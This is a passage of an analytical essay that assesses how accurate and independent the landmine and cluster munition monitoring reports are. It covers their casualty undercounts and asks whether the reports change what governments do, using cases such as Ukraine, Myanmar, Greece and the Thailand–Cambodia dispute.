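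Senegal denied that its troops had used antipersonnel mines in Guinea-Bissau. Guinea-Bissau's government also denied using them, but said it would try to identify the culprits and bring them to justice, which suggests it believed someone had used them. Landmine Monitor (2000) recorded both denials in its summary of the year but no retraction, leaving readers unable to determine whether either government's forces had used the mines.

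Other accusations became firmer over time. Landmine Monitor (2000) reported that Ethiopia and Eritrea blamed each other for mines laid in their border war. It cited serious, independent reports that Eritrean forces had used mines, but on Ethiopia it had only Eritrea's allegation and observers' concern that both sides might have used them. Landmine Monitor (2005) stated as fact that Ethiopia had used antipersonnel mines in the war. By then Ethiopia had joined the treaty and renounced the weapon.

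Russia later confirmed an accusation that it had partly denied. In August 2005 its military officials told the Monitor that defence ministry forces had not used antipersonnel mines in Chechnya in 2004 or 2005. The Monitor printed the denial but kept Russia on its list of confirmed users. In June 2006 Russian officials told the Monitor that Russian forces, including defence ministry troops, were still using such mines in Chechnya (Landmine Monitor 2006). They did not retract the statement about 2004 and 2005, but their admission made it much harder to believe.

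The editors sometimes held back when they could easily have accused a government. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Ukraine accused Russian forces of laying antipersonnel mines on Ukrainian territory. The editors could not confirm this, and they found that some of the reported minefields were apparently fakes or areas with trip flares. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, they heard accusations against Rwanda, Uganda and Zimbabwe but could not verify who had laid the mines. They urged the treaty's parties to ask the three governments for clarification.

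None of these editions reports that any of the accusations proved false. This is only moderately reassuring, because an accusation can also go unrefuted when nobody manages to investigate it.

### A higher bar for parties

The editors appear to ask for more evidence before naming a party as a user of mines. In one of the clearest cases, a mine killed and injured people in Turkey's Hakkari province in May 2009. Prosecutors in Van found that the mine belonged to the Turkish military and that soldiers had planted it on a commander's orders. A military court sentenced a brigadier general to six years and eight months in prison for causing death and injury by negligence.

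In 2014 Landmine Monitor still listed the case among "allegations" that "remain unresolved". The editors had some reason to be careful, since the verdict was under appeal and the charge did not mention a breach of the treaty. But the same edition confirmed new use by Myanmar, a non-party, on weaker published evidence than there was against the Turkish commander. For that period it cited a single report from the Free Burma Rangers, an aid group that works in the conflict areas. The report was easy to believe because Myanmar's army had used mines every year since the Monitor began.

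The 2025 edition was likewise quicker to name Iran, a non-party, than Ukraine. The editors may be wary of accusing a party of breaking its promise, but the campaign also has an interest in avoiding such findings, because a violation by a party makes the treaty look weaker. The published reports don't show which reason matters more.

### Violations the editors missed

Nobody can count the violations that remain secret. The known cases are those that eventually came to light, often because a government disclosed them.

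Yemen was the first party whose armed forces the Monitor confirmed had used antipersonnel mines. Government troops laid them at Bani Jarmooz in 2011, during the uprising against President Ali Abdullah Saleh. The 2012 edition reported no confirmed use by a party. In May 2013, 15 governments called for an investigation, and that November the Yemeni prime minister's office admitted a "violation". The Monitor therefore took about two years to confirm a violation in a country where campaigners could work, although civil conflict made the work harder.

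Some stockpiles also escaped notice. The editors' fact sheet from about 2000 listed Côte d'Ivoire as having no antipersonnel mines. An inventory inspection later found 1,526 mines of four types, which the country finished destroying in February 2014. Some of them may have arrived after the fact sheet came out, but the discovery shows that a published figure of zero proves little when nobody outside the government has checked the depots.

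The Monitor is probably worst at detecting transfers. By 2014 the editors had never conclusively documented one state sending antipersonnel mines to another. Yet mines had suddenly appeared in Sudan and Yemen, and the editors suspected some kind of market. Somebody must have supplied at least some of these mines without the Monitor detecting it.

Even when the editors hear of possible violations, they may be unable to follow them up. In 2013 the charity Refugees International reported that several UN and aid sources had accused South Sudan's army of laying antipersonnel mines in civilian areas of Jonglei state. The UN's mine service had been unable to investigate, and the army denied the charge. With no proof from the charity or the UN, the editors left it as an allegation. If the sources were right, the Monitor failed to confirm a real violation.

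Production can also go unnoticed for years. The Cluster Munition Monitor listed Ukraine as a producer based on a rocket test conducted seven years earlier. Ukraine was not a party to the convention, so had not violated it.

### Who writes and pays for the reports

Supporters of the bans produce all three monitors, and governments that support the bans pay much of the cost. Austria, one of the governments most active in promoting the TPNW, funded the Ban Monitor's 2026 edition. Norway and Austria have also helped fund the Landmine Monitor and the Cluster Munition Monitor.

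The people who write the monitoring reports are often also campaigners. Human Rights Watch, a founding member of the ICBL, edited the first Landmine Monitor, and Landmine Monitor (2014) describes the project as providing research for the two campaigns. The project's supervising committee in 2014 included Norwegian People's Aid, which publishes the Ban Monitor, so the three monitors are not fully independent of one another. Landmine Monitor (2019) lists Danish Demining Group and DanChurchAid on the committee, and both clear mines and depend on donors taking the problem seriously.

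Campaigners are also not always clearly separate from friendly governments. In *Humanitarian Arms Control*, a critical study of the landmine campaign, Hynek examined the Canadian government's dealings with groups under the umbrella of Mines Action Canada, including over funding. Mines Action Canada sat on the Monitor's committee in 2014 and 2019.

More broadly, the legal scholar Kenneth Anderson (2000), in *The Ottawa Convention Banning Landmines*, questioned the popular view that campaigners had made international law more democratic. He disputed that "international civil society" is democratic or comes from below. In a version of the argument published as a book chapter, he argued that the treaty helped global elites gain influence at the expense of democratic processes, which he held can only be local. Beier, a Canadian political scientist, similarly warned that the ICBL's claim to express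 global civil society might go beyond its real foundations, and was concerned about voices from the most heavily mined areas.

These criticisms concern who has the right to speak for the public, but an unelected group can still identify a mine correctly. Landmine Monitor's 2000 edition defended its role on narrower grounds, saying that governments' own reports needed an independent check and that its analysis aimed to be "critical but constructive". This is a good defense of factual findings, because a government can refute them with evidence. Russia and South Korea, for example, changed the published estimates by releasing their own totals.

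Anderson's objection is stronger when the editors decide what a treaty means. The 1999 edition argued that governments' interpretation of the ban on assistance should be "as broad as possible". No meeting of governments had agreed to that reading, and some parties openly preferred a narrower one. The objection is also stronger against the Ban Monitor's findings on assistance, because a state may accept every fact in them and still reasonably reject the conclusion.

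### Criticism of friendly governments

The monitors criticised Canada, Norway and Austria even though these governments had paid for them or helped create the treaties, which suggests that they did not simply serve such governments. Canada led the negotiations for the Mine Ban Treaty, yet the 1999 edition criticised it, along with Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, for legal provisions or statements that protected their soldiers in joint operations with allies still using mines. The edition also argued that Norway, Germany and five other signatories would probably break the treaty if they let the United States keep storing mines on their territory.

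Austria wrote the treaty's first draft, but the editors' fact sheet from about 2000 still listed it among the countries keeping antivehicle mines that a person might set off. The Ban Monitor also rates Norway, its publisher's home country, non-compatible for supporting nuclear deterrence, and in earlier years it rated Kazakhstan, one of the TPNW's most active supporters, non-compliant.

These findings are good evidence that the authors can criticise friendly governments. They are weaker evidence of the authors' independence from the campaigns, because nearly all the findings supported a stricter ban, which the campaigns wanted.

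Findings that embarrass the campaign itself are a better test of bias. In two such cases, the editors could have said much less than they did. The 1999 edition gave great prominence to mine-laying by three signatories, just as the treaty was taking effect. The editors have also reported Ukraine's use of mines, although cautiously, while the ICBL was trying to keep states in the treaty.

Both alarming and encouraging news can help the campaign, which complicates the test. It can cite large stockpiles to argue for urgent action and falling numbers to argue that the ban works. In 1999 the editors reported that deminers seemed to be removing more mines than fighters were laying. This undercut the gloomier estimates of the mid-1990s, but the editors credited the improvement mainly to the movement against mines, and they gave much less evidence for that cause than for the trend. The campaign's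 influence is easier to see in such explanations than in the findings about particular governments.

### Errors by official inspectors

Legal access does not prevent large errors. When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, it declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and inspectors supervised their removal and destruction. But inspectors also found gaps in Syria's declaration and traces of undeclared chemicals in their samples, and spent years asking for explanations. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. A joint investigation by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons held the Syrian government responsible.

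The inspectors and the landmine editors erred in opposite directions. Inspectors start from a government's declaration, so they may miss whatever it leaves out. The editors repeated a figure for China's stock, based on foreign officials' estimates, that was probably far too high.

The inspectors could visit the declared sites and test what they had been told. Their samples and interviews showed that Syria's declaration was incomplete long before they could establish what was missing. The Landmine Monitor had no comparable way to test either figure for China, and it corrected the old figure only when two Chinese officials chose to give it a new one.

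## How complete are the casualty counts?

The Landmine Monitor's casualty counts are almost certainly too low, unlike its early stockpile estimates, which were mostly too high. Landmines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10 percent more than in 2024, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). The Monitor's researchers count only the cases that reach them and add no estimate for those they suspect they have missed.

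### How a casualty enters the record

A casualty is anyone killed or injured, including people whose survival nobody recorded. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) gives at least 1,955 killed and 4,930 injured for 2025. Presumably, the fate of another 44 casualties is unknown.

Some countries, such as Colombia, have a national database that collects reports from hospitals, police and clearance organisations. Elsewhere, the researchers rely on much the same sources as they do for mine use, including transparency reports, ACLED and local news. Myanmar has no national mine authority, and Development Media Group reported that incident data there usually depend on independent local outlets and other credible sources. When several sources cover the same country, the researchers have to match entries by date, place and victim to avoid counting an explosion twice if it appears in both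 a newspaper and a hospital's records.

Researchers also have to decide what exploded. The Landmine Monitor counts casualties from mines of all types, unexploded submunitions and other explosive remnants of war, such as old shells. It leaves out people hit by an airstrike or by a shell as it lands. The Cluster Munition Monitor counts both the victims of a cluster munition attack and anyone hurt later by unexploded submunitions. Those later victims belong in both reports, so adding the two world totals would count some people twice.

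It can be difficult to identify the device that caused a casualty. In 2021, media in Chile described two survivors of a 1995 accident as victims of a cluster munition remnant, but the researchers' inquiries pointed to an anti-aircraft shell. The opposite mistake, failing to attribute a casualty to a cluster munition, is probably more common. The Cluster Munition Coalition thinks submunitions may cause dozens or even hundreds of the casualties that countries record each year under explosive remnants generally.

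Casualty counts can vary widely with the source and definition used, as they do for Nigeria. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* (2026) listed 296 casualties there, using ACLED's data. Nigeria's own transparency report gave 577 and attributed them all to antipersonnel mines. The same number appears in a UN database for the north-east of the country, but a third of the incidents in that database were airstrikes and artillery fire. If those incidents also caused a third of the casualties, the remaining incidents caused about 385, which is 30 percent more than the Monitor counted. The Monitor's researchers called their figure a conservative minimum.

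Governments can also underreport casualties. Colombia has never reported any cluster munition victims, although a case before the Inter-American Court of Human Rights identified 17 civilians killed and 27 injured in a cluster munition attack at Santo Domingo in 1998. The Convention on Cluster Munitions obliges parties to help victims on their territory, so a government that reports none can avoid acknowledging that duty.

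### Myanmar and Syria in 2025

The June data listed 745 casualties in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria. The Monitor's annual report in November listed 1,891 in Myanmar and again 1,602 in Syria, according to ABC News.

Myanmar's June figure was provisional. It came only from UNICEF, the UN children's agency, because the researchers had not finished compiling the country's total from many sources, as they normally do. The November total was 1,146 higher.

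The people added for 2025 were probably mostly civilians, with some fighters, as in the previous year. UNICEF's *Myanmar Landmine and Explosive Ordnance Incidents Information*, which counts civilians, gives 1,082 casualties for 2024. The Monitor found 2,029, of whom 86 percent were civilians, according to Burma News International's *Myanmar records world’s highest landmine casualties as conflict intensifies, says Landmine Monitor*. That makes about 1,745 civilians, so fighters account for less than a third of the gap, and the rest were civilians whom UNICEF had not counted. The civilian share of the world total also fell, from 95 percent in June to 84 percent in November, as one would expect if the researchers had replaced a civilian count with one that included fighters.

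UNICEF's count also seems to include reports that arrived late. UNICEF had recorded 450 casualties in the first nine months of 2025 and 745 by the end of the year. Without late reports, the monthly rate in the last three months would have been almost twice the earlier rate.

Syria's figure probably didn't change because the researchers had already finished most of their work on it. The notes to the June data included warnings about the sources for Myanmar and Nigeria but not for Syria. But Syria's count could still be incomplete. Loren Persi, who leads the research for the Cluster Munition Monitor, said that the high casualties from the wars in Syria and Yemen became known only years later, and expected the same for Ukraine (UN News, *Ukraine records highest toll from cluster munitions for third year running*, 2025).

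The revision moved Myanmar ahead of Syria. Syria's total was more than twice Myanmar's in June, but by November Myanmar had the most casualties in the world for the third year running. Landmine Monitor had recorded 6,279 casualties worldwide for 2024. If the researchers had kept the placeholder for Myanmar, the 2025 total would have been 5,783, an 8 percent fall instead of a 10 percent rise.

### The jump in cluster munition casualties

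MAG (2026) reported that recorded cluster munition casualties rose by nearly 240 percent in 2025. The arithmetic is correct, but the totals for 2024 and 2025 don't cover the same groups of people.

| Recorded casualties | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 314 | 1,063 |
| From attacks | 257 | 946 |
| From remnants | 57 | 117 |
| In Ukraine | 208 | 927 |
| Civilians | 314 | about 925 |

The 2024 total excludes all soldiers because reporting on them was too unreliable (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, 2025). ACLED's entries for that year suggested that cluster munitions had killed some 180 Ukrainian and Russian soldiers, but these were unconfirmed estimates, often made by the opposing side. The 2025 total includes people who were not civilians, but the press release from Mines Action Canada does not explain the change.

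The last figure in the table is a calculation. Human Rights Watch (2026) noted that civilians made up 87 percent of the casualties with a recorded status. If the same share holds for all 1,063 casualties, about 138 were not civilians, and including them accounts for 18 percent of the increase. Civilian casualties would still have almost tripled. The effect could be larger if many of those without a recorded status were soldiers.

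Ukraine accounts for 719 of the 749 additional casualties. The war became more dangerous for civilians, but not by enough to explain this increase. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022* (2026) reported 14,656 civilians killed or injured by all weapons, 31 percent more than in 2024. Action on Armed Violence, a British research group, found a 26 percent rise. It recorded fewer attacks than the year before, but each killed or injured 4.8 civilians on average, up from 3.6 (Ara's *Fewer attacks but more deaths* (2026)). A 31 percent rise would have taken Ukraine's cluster munition casualties from 208 to about 270, far below the 927 recorded.

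Most of the increase must therefore come from heavier use of cluster munitions against populated places, from better recording, or from both. Some of the increase is clearly real. On 7 March 2025 a Russian attack on Dobropillia, in the Donetsk region, killed 11 civilians and injured 48. UN investigators concluded that a rocket system had "likely" fired cluster munitions and that these caused a significant number of the casualties. By comparison, the Monitor recorded 193 casualties from cluster munition attacks in Ukraine in all of 2024. The Dobropillia attack also involved other weapons, so nobody knows exactly how many of its 59 casualties the submunitions caused.

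In 2024, the researchers knew of about 40 further cluster munition attacks in Ukraine for which no source gave a number of casualties. If sources gave numbers for a larger share of attacks in 2025, the total would have risen even without more attacks. The editors also left out 116 civilian casualties from unverified attacks that Russian sources alleged took place on Russian territory in 2024.

The earlier figures for Ukraine make it even harder to treat the series as a measure of use. Recorded casualties from cluster munition attacks fell from 890 in 2022 to 90 in 2023, rose to 193 in 2024, and reached at least 810 in 2025. Remnants caused only 117 casualties worldwide in 2025, so attacks must have caused at least 810 of Ukraine's 927. Between 2023 and 2025, attack casualties rose about ninefold, while civilian casualties from all weapons rose 70 percent. A few large attacks on towns could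 produce swings like these, but so could changes in what observers managed to identify, and it is impossible to tell from the published totals how much each contributed.

### How many people are missing?

The Monitor's count for Myanmar may be far too low. After it recorded 1,003 casualties there for 2023, its researcher Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan said the true number was quite possibly double or triple that, because fighting prevented surveys on the ground and the country had no medical surveillance system (Taipei Times (2024)). This was an informed guess, not a statistical estimate. If he was right, between 2,000 and 3,000 people were killed or injured in 2023, at least about as many as the 2,029 the Monitor recorded for 2024. Better reporting could then explain much of the recorded doubling from 2023 to 2024, though the conflict was also spreading.

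The gap is easier to quantify for cluster munitions. The Cluster Munition Coalition had recorded 24,816 casualties from the mid-1960s to the end of 2024. Estimates for individual countries for the years before the convention took effect in 2010 add up to at least 56,800. On that estimate, researchers have recorded fewer than half of the casualties. Other global estimates range from 86,600 to 100,000, which would make the recorded share 25 to 29 percent. The coalition treats these higher figures cautiously because they are extrapolated from small samples that may not represent whole countries.

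None of these ratios can be used to correct the total for 2025. Much of the historical gap dates from conflicts such as the American bombing of Laos, when nobody was keeping a comparable record. Researchers today have phones, satellite internet and event databases, but they cannot reach some front lines.

Statisticians can estimate missing cases by comparing two lists that different people compiled independently. Suppose a hospital list has 200 victims, a press list has 300, and 100 people appear on both. The press list includes half of the victims on the hospital list. If it also includes half of all victims, the true total is about 600, although the two lists together name only 400. Statisticians need the names or other details of the victims on each list, because a national total doesn't show the overlap. The method underestimates the total if both lists tend to miss the same people, which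 is a risk in Myanmar because different organisations may rely on the same local news outlets.

The share of casualties who died is a rougher clue to how complete a count is. In the June data, it ranged from 7 to 37 percent among the countries with the most casualties. The type of device and the quality of medical care explain some of this range. But a death is more likely to be reported in the news than a lost foot, so a high share of deaths may also mean that many injuries went unrecorded.

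### Comparing years and countries

The counts are most useful for following one country over several years, provided that the same kinds of sources cover it throughout and the researchers don't change who they include. This works better for a country with an established national database than for one at war. Even with such a database, a small change from one year to the next may disappear when late reports arrive. The Cluster Munition Coalition itself warns that poor access and inconsistent reporting make it difficult to identify definite short-term trends from yearly totals.

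Casualties in Syria rose by more than 50 percent in 2025, which Moser-Puangsuwan attributed to people returning home after the fall of the Assad government. Those returns were probably the main cause, but the end of the war may also have made it easier for local groups and journalists to report accidents that they would previously have missed.

Percentages can mislead when researchers know little about most victims. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by Ukraine* that around two-fifths of cluster munition casualties in 2025 were children. That would be about 425 children, but the Monitor's main findings, published by Handicap International, recorded at least 34. The two-fifths figure probably applies only to the small group of casualties whose ages were recorded.

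The totals are a poor way to rank governments by their conduct, because they show where people were hurt, not who hurt them. People in Laos still step on submunitions that American aircraft dropped more than 50 years ago. Ukraine's cluster munition total includes the victims of Russian attacks. Most of the 40 countries with casualties in the June data were parties to the Mine Ban Treaty, and many were dealing with explosives from old wars or mines laid by armed groups.

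Secrecy distorts casualty counts as well as findings on mine use. Croatia, with fewer than ten casualties, appeared in the June data, but Iran and North Korea did not, despite evidence of recent mine-laying in both countries.

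## Do the reports change what governments do?

Monitoring reports often get a government to answer an accusation, and they can keep an overdue obligation on the agenda for years. There is much less evidence that they stop a government from using or acquiring a banned weapon once it thinks it needs one. Most of the evidence is about landmines, which have the longest record of findings and official responses.

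### How a finding reaches a government

The ICBL publishes the Landmine Monitor shortly before the parties' yearly meeting or as it begins. Its staff presented the 2025 edition to journalists in Geneva on 1 December, the day that year's meeting opened, according to UNOG Newsroom. Delegates then have several days to question governments about the report's findings, and the ICBL can also speak at the meeting. The parties also hold talks each June. At the June 2025 talks, an ICBL campaigner approached Poland's delegate about the country's decision to withdraw from the treaty.

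A government accused of breaking the treaty may also hear from the Committee on Cooperative Compliance, a small group of parties that the membership set up in 2014. The committee discusses the accusation with the government and reports to the other parties, usually in polite and general terms. It cannot inspect anything or impose a penalty.

The committee came seven years after Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch, one of the ICBL's leaders, had asked for something like it. According to the text Human Rights Watch published, he told the parties in November 2007 that their first ten years had proved the sceptics wrong, and that a strict disarmament treaty could succeed without intrusive verification, even with non-governmental groups as its main monitors. But he also said that the parties had no real system for following up doubts about compliance. They had dealt with each case ad hoc, relying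 heavily on the ICBL, the Red Cross and whichever diplomats were willing to act, and had never made Article 8, the treaty's formal procedure for questioning another party, ready for use.

Goose credited the success largely to the "like-mindedness" of the parties. If he was right, weak follow-up did little harm in those years because most governments had joined intending to comply. Many had little to give up. Of the 166 parties in 2025, 67 had never possessed antipersonnel mines, except in some cases a few for training. Their compliance with the ban on stockpiles is very weak evidence of whether monitoring works.

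### Missed deadlines for destroying stockpiles

Goose complained in 2007 that Afghanistan and Cape Verde had missed their four-year deadlines for destroying stockpiles. Belarus had said it would miss its deadline, and there was serious doubt that Ukraine would meet its own. Afghanistan, Cape Verde and Belarus have since finished destroying their stockpiles. According to the ICBL, only Greece and Ukraine still had stocks to destroy by late 2025.

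Greece's deadline passed in March 2008, a few months after the speech. By the end of 2024 it had disposed of about 83 percent of the 1,568,167 mines it originally reported, leaving 261,347. It signed its latest contract, with a Croatian company, in May 2023, and the work stopped in early 2025 while the company improved its plant. Ukraine's deadline was June 2010. It has destroyed more than 3.4 million mines, just over half its original stock, but it has declared the same 3,364,433 remaining mines every year since 2020.

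A paper for the December 2025 meeting of the parties, published by UNODA (2025), describes both states as being in "non-compliance", which is as blunt as the campaign's own language. Neither state has faced any penalty. The editors hardly needed to detect these violations, because both governments declare their stocks, but the ICBL could raise the matter every year. That may have helped with Greece, though a contract signed 15 years after the deadline is weak evidence that pressure worked.

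Ukraine's delay had much more serious consequences. All but 605 of its remaining mines are PFM-series mines, the small plastic type that rockets scattered over Izium in 2022. If Ukraine had met its deadline, its forces would have had no PFM mines to fire except any they had captured. The delay, which the parties had tolerated for more than a decade, left Ukraine with the means to break the treaty's central rule. Ukraine now says it will destroy the stock after the war.

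### Mines kept for training

Goose also complained that parties widely abused the exception that lets them keep mines for training and research. The treaty allows only the minimum number "absolutely necessary", but he said many parties kept more than they needed and never used them.

Forty-five parties that once held mines now keep none, but another 62 still kept some in 2025. Finland kept the most, with more than 15,000. Twenty-one parties each held between about 1,000 and 6,000, for a total of about 63,000. Oman, Burundi, Cape Verde and Togo have never reported using up any mines in training. The ICBL argues that keeping mines for years without using them could amount to stockpiling. Some of the items governments report are inert or have no fuzes, so the totals overstate the number of working weapons.

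Even when a country gives up its mines, outside pressure may not be the reason. Angola disposed of its last 511 mines in 2024 and gave the weather and the mines' poor condition as its reasons.

In November 2024 the parties agreed that their president should contact any government that provides no information on its training mines for two years running. Some diplomats called this an early warning mechanism. The agreement came 17 years after Goose's speech and still doesn't set a maximum number of training mines. Finland's case shows why he was concerned. The country left the treaty in January 2026 and has said it intends to lay mines along its border with Russia. But its training stock would provide only about 11 mines for each kilometre of that 1,340-kilometre border, so the loophole did not give it a usable arsenal.

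### The response to Ukraine

The parties have been gentle with Ukraine over its use of mines. In June 2024 the compliance committee wrote that it "appreciates Ukraine's engagement" and hoped to resolve the Izium case as soon as possible, with talks continuing up to the review conference that November. Ukraine gave the parties a case number for its investigation, which suggests military prosecutors opened the case in 2023. It gave no update at later meetings. The ICBL's 2025 edition describes these exchanges in detail but mentions no Article 8 request about Ukraine, and no party seems to have sent one.

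The review conference's final declaration condemned the use of mines "by any actor", which covers Ukraine without naming it. Governments had been more direct about Russia. At least 46 countries besides Ukraine had condemned Russia's mine use or expressed concern about it, even though Russia never joined the treaty.

The American decision to send Ukraine antipersonnel mines, announced five days before the conference, was a similar test. At least 29 countries and the European Union expressed concern, but the criticism was selective in both directions. Only 11 of the 46 governments that criticised Russia also objected in their own name to the American mines, although some of the others may have felt that the EU had spoken for them. Of the 29 governments that objected to the transfer, 18 were not among the 46.

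Sympathy for a country under invasion probably explains much of this. Many of the parties best placed to press Ukraine were also supplying it with weapons, and a formal request would have publicly aligned them with Russia.

The parties were firmer about Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty, announced in July 2025. In a draft law, Ukraine argued that Russia's invasion was a "fundamental change of circumstances", which can justify suspending some agreements under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Ukraine said it had relied on the 1994 Budapest Memorandum when it joined the treaty. In that memorandum, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States promised not to use force against Ukraine.

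The ICBL's editors, drawing on work by Human Rights Watch, replied that the Mine Ban Treaty applies "under any circumstances", allows no reservations and does not let a state at war withdraw. They also argued that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention rules out Ukraine's argument during an armed conflict. This last point is weaker than they suggest, because Article 73 only leaves open what happens to treaties when hostilities break out. Their best argument is that governments that ban a weapon of war must expect wars, so a war can hardly count as an unforeseen change.

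In December 2025 the parties accepted this conclusion. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson 2026) reports that their final document affirmed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation" and called on Ukraine to engage further. Ukraine did not attend the meeting. The parties could reject the suspension without establishing any disputed facts, since Ukraine had announced it in writing. They also had an interest in protecting the treaty from similar claims by others. But as far as outsiders can tell, the decision did not stop the mine-laying. The Monitor's 2026 edition still named Ukraine among the states with new mine use, according to ABC News.

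### Thailand invokes Article 8

Goose had spoken of a formal request under Article 8 as something that might never be necessary. Thailand made one in July 2025. On 16 July three of its soldiers stepped on a mine while patrolling near the Cambodian border. A week later another mine took a soldier's leg and injured four others, and four days of fighting followed. Thailand accused Cambodia, also a party to the treaty, of laying new PMN-2 mines, a type that Thailand said it did not stockpile. The request then went slowly:

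- On 24 July Thailand wrote to the UN Secretary-General to ask for clarification from Cambodia.
- On 22 August it sent further information, which the Secretary-General had requested.
- On 28 August its UN ambassador discussed the request with him.
- In October Cambodia replied, and the Secretary-General's office passed the answer to Thailand.

Thailand's ambassador had confirmed Cambodia's reply by 15 October, so Cambodia met the treaty's 28-day deadline only if Thailand's request reached it in September or later. Experts could have been at the border by 21 September if the parties had used the treaty's fastest route to a special meeting and then sent a mission, but Thailand waited until October for the first written answer.

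The evidence that someone had laid new mines was fairly good. On 4 August Thai troops recovered 18 mines from a position that Cambodian forces had occupied during the fighting, two of them in the ground and 16 in a sack. A British mine expert who had worked in Cambodia studied images from the Thai military and Reuters and judged that the mines had been in the ground for a few months at most. Cambodia said that the mines were old and on its own side of the border, and that shifting soil and floods could make old mines look new. The expert found it hard to believe that floodwater could clean mines and "bury them tidily again".

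Much of the physical evidence came from the Thai army, which was a party to the dispute with Cambodia, and a mine's condition cannot show who laid it. Cambodia was right that nobody independent had investigated. The Monitor's 2026 finding of use by "unconfirmed actors" fits this evidence.

The two governments also tried to deal with the mines directly. On 10 September their defence ministers agreed to set up a joint clearance task force within a week and to start identifying pilot areas within a month. In mid-October the border was still closed, and Thailand was complaining that Cambodia would not cooperate on clearance. Fighting broke out again in December and halted humanitarian demining, according to Mine Action Review's *Thailand*. By then or soon afterwards, Thailand had written to the UN Security Council and to the president-designate of the parties' meeting.

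Thailand says mines injured 13 of its soldiers between July 2025 and February 2026. The incidents in the ICBL's 2025 edition already add up to 15 injuries by the end of August, so the two sources must count them differently.

There is no sign that the parties ever sent a fact-finding mission. Abramson's account of their December 2025 meeting does not mention the dispute, and if experts had questioned soldiers on both sides, the editors would probably have said more about who laid the mines. Article 8 led to an exchange of letters but did not settle who was responsible.

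Findlay predicted in 1999 that governments would avoid Article 8 because any request would amount to a public accusation. Thailand wanted to accuse its neighbour publicly, and three weeks after sending its request it presented its evidence in Geneva to 40 diplomats from countries in the treaty. Governments friendly to Ukraine had reason to avoid accusing it publicly. If only adversaries are willing to use the procedure, other governments can easily dismiss even a well-founded request as part of a quarrel.

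### Producers, exporters and users outside the treaty

The first Landmine Monitor, in 1999, counted 54 countries that had made antipersonnel mines and 16 that had not given up making them. By 2025 the list of 16 was down to 12. Iraq, Serbia and Türkiye had come off it after joining the treaty, Egypt and the United States had come off after ending production, and Armenia had been added. The Monitor has also revised its original count of 54 and now confirms 51 past and present producers, although it names 52.

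About nine-tenths of the fall from 54 to 12 had already happened when the first monitoring report came out. The campaign against mines may well have caused some of that early fall, but the reports cannot have.

Some of the remaining producers are developing new mines despite the publicity. India's army reportedly received the first of 700,000 "Nipun" mines in late 2021. In South Korea, a company displayed an artillery-delivered antipersonnel mine at an arms fair in October 2024, and the government plans mass production in 2030 or 2031, according to its procurement budget. In earlier years the defence ministry answered questions about production, but it did not reply in 2025. Russia still appeared to be making or developing mines in 2026, according to Global Rift, which cites that year's Monitor.

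The record on exports looks better. At least nine non-parties have announced formal export moratoriums at some point, including China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The editors had not conclusively documented any transfers between governments until the United States sent mines to Ukraine in 2024, though they had probably missed some. Iran claims to have stopped exporting mines in 1997, yet deminers in Afghanistan later found hundreds of Iranian mines stamped 1999 and 2000. In his 2007 speech, Goose cited detailed allegations by UN monitors that Eritrea and Ethiopia, both parties to the treaty, had supplied mines to factions in Somalia, which both governments denied.

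The number of governments using mines fell for years and then rose. The Monitor confirmed use by Myanmar and Russia in its 2007 edition and by Myanmar alone in 2019. Its 2025 and 2026 editions each named five governments. Better evidence from soldiers' phones may explain some of the increase, but the war in Ukraine alone added two large armies to those using mines.

### What caused the decline?

The usual explanation is stigma. Campaigners publicized the harm that mines do, the treaty turned disapproval into law, and governments outside the treaty came to see mines as an embarrassment. The ICBL credits the halt in exports to "the mine ban movement and the stigma created by the Mine Ban Treaty". The treaty may have helped to keep exports low, but it cannot have started the decline. The ICBL itself dates the start of the halt to the mid-1990s, before the treaty existed, and the American moratorium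 on exports dates from October 1992.

Case studies partly credit the campaign against landmines for changes in what governments do. Richard Price's *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998) argued that campaigners forced governments to justify a weapon they had taken for granted, partly by linking mines to older taboos such as the one on chemical weapons. Adam Bower's *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) argued that the treaty also influenced states that had not joined it, including the United States. Neither work isolates the effect of the yearly reports, because Price wrote before the first Landmine Monitor appeared and Bower studied the effect of the treaty as a whole.

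Statistical research on "naming and shaming" mostly concerns human rights abuses, and its results are mixed. Emilie Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) compared 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 and found that governments often reduced some abuses after public criticism but continued or increased others. Amanda Murdie and David Davis's *Shaming and Blaming* (2012) found that criticism by human rights groups worked better where the groups were also active inside the country or where other governments and organisations added pressure. Governments may respond differently to criticism of mine use, particularly in wartime. Murdie and Davis's result does fit the Ukrainian case, though, in which campaigners had good access to officials but many allied governments were reluctant to press Ukraine.

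Falling military demand for mines is a strong rival explanation. The commander of Latvia's armed forces said in January 2024 that more modern weapons could achieve at least the same effect as mines. He added that mines did little against mechanised or heavily armed troops and that guarding minefields around the clock would take many soldiers. Finland's military wrote in 2022 that it did not see antipersonnel mines as a critical capability. If commanders in countries bordering Russia thought this, many others presumably gave up mines without much regret. However, the Latvian and Finnish militaries had spent years adapting to the ban, so the treaty may have caused some of their low demand.

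The United States shows how hard it is to separate restraint from low demand. It stayed outside the treaty, but Abramson notes that it stopped making mines and used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. It was fighting long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, which suggests some restraint. But an army has little reason to mine the roads it patrols in an occupied country, so low demand could explain much of this behaviour.

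Armies also use fewer defensive mines when they have fewer wars to fight. Mine use in Myanmar and Russia supports this explanation, because it has followed the fighting much more closely than the publicity. The Monitor has named Myanmar's army in every edition since 1999, but the army kept laying mines, and laid more as fighting spread after the 2021 coup. Russia's use grew greatly with its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

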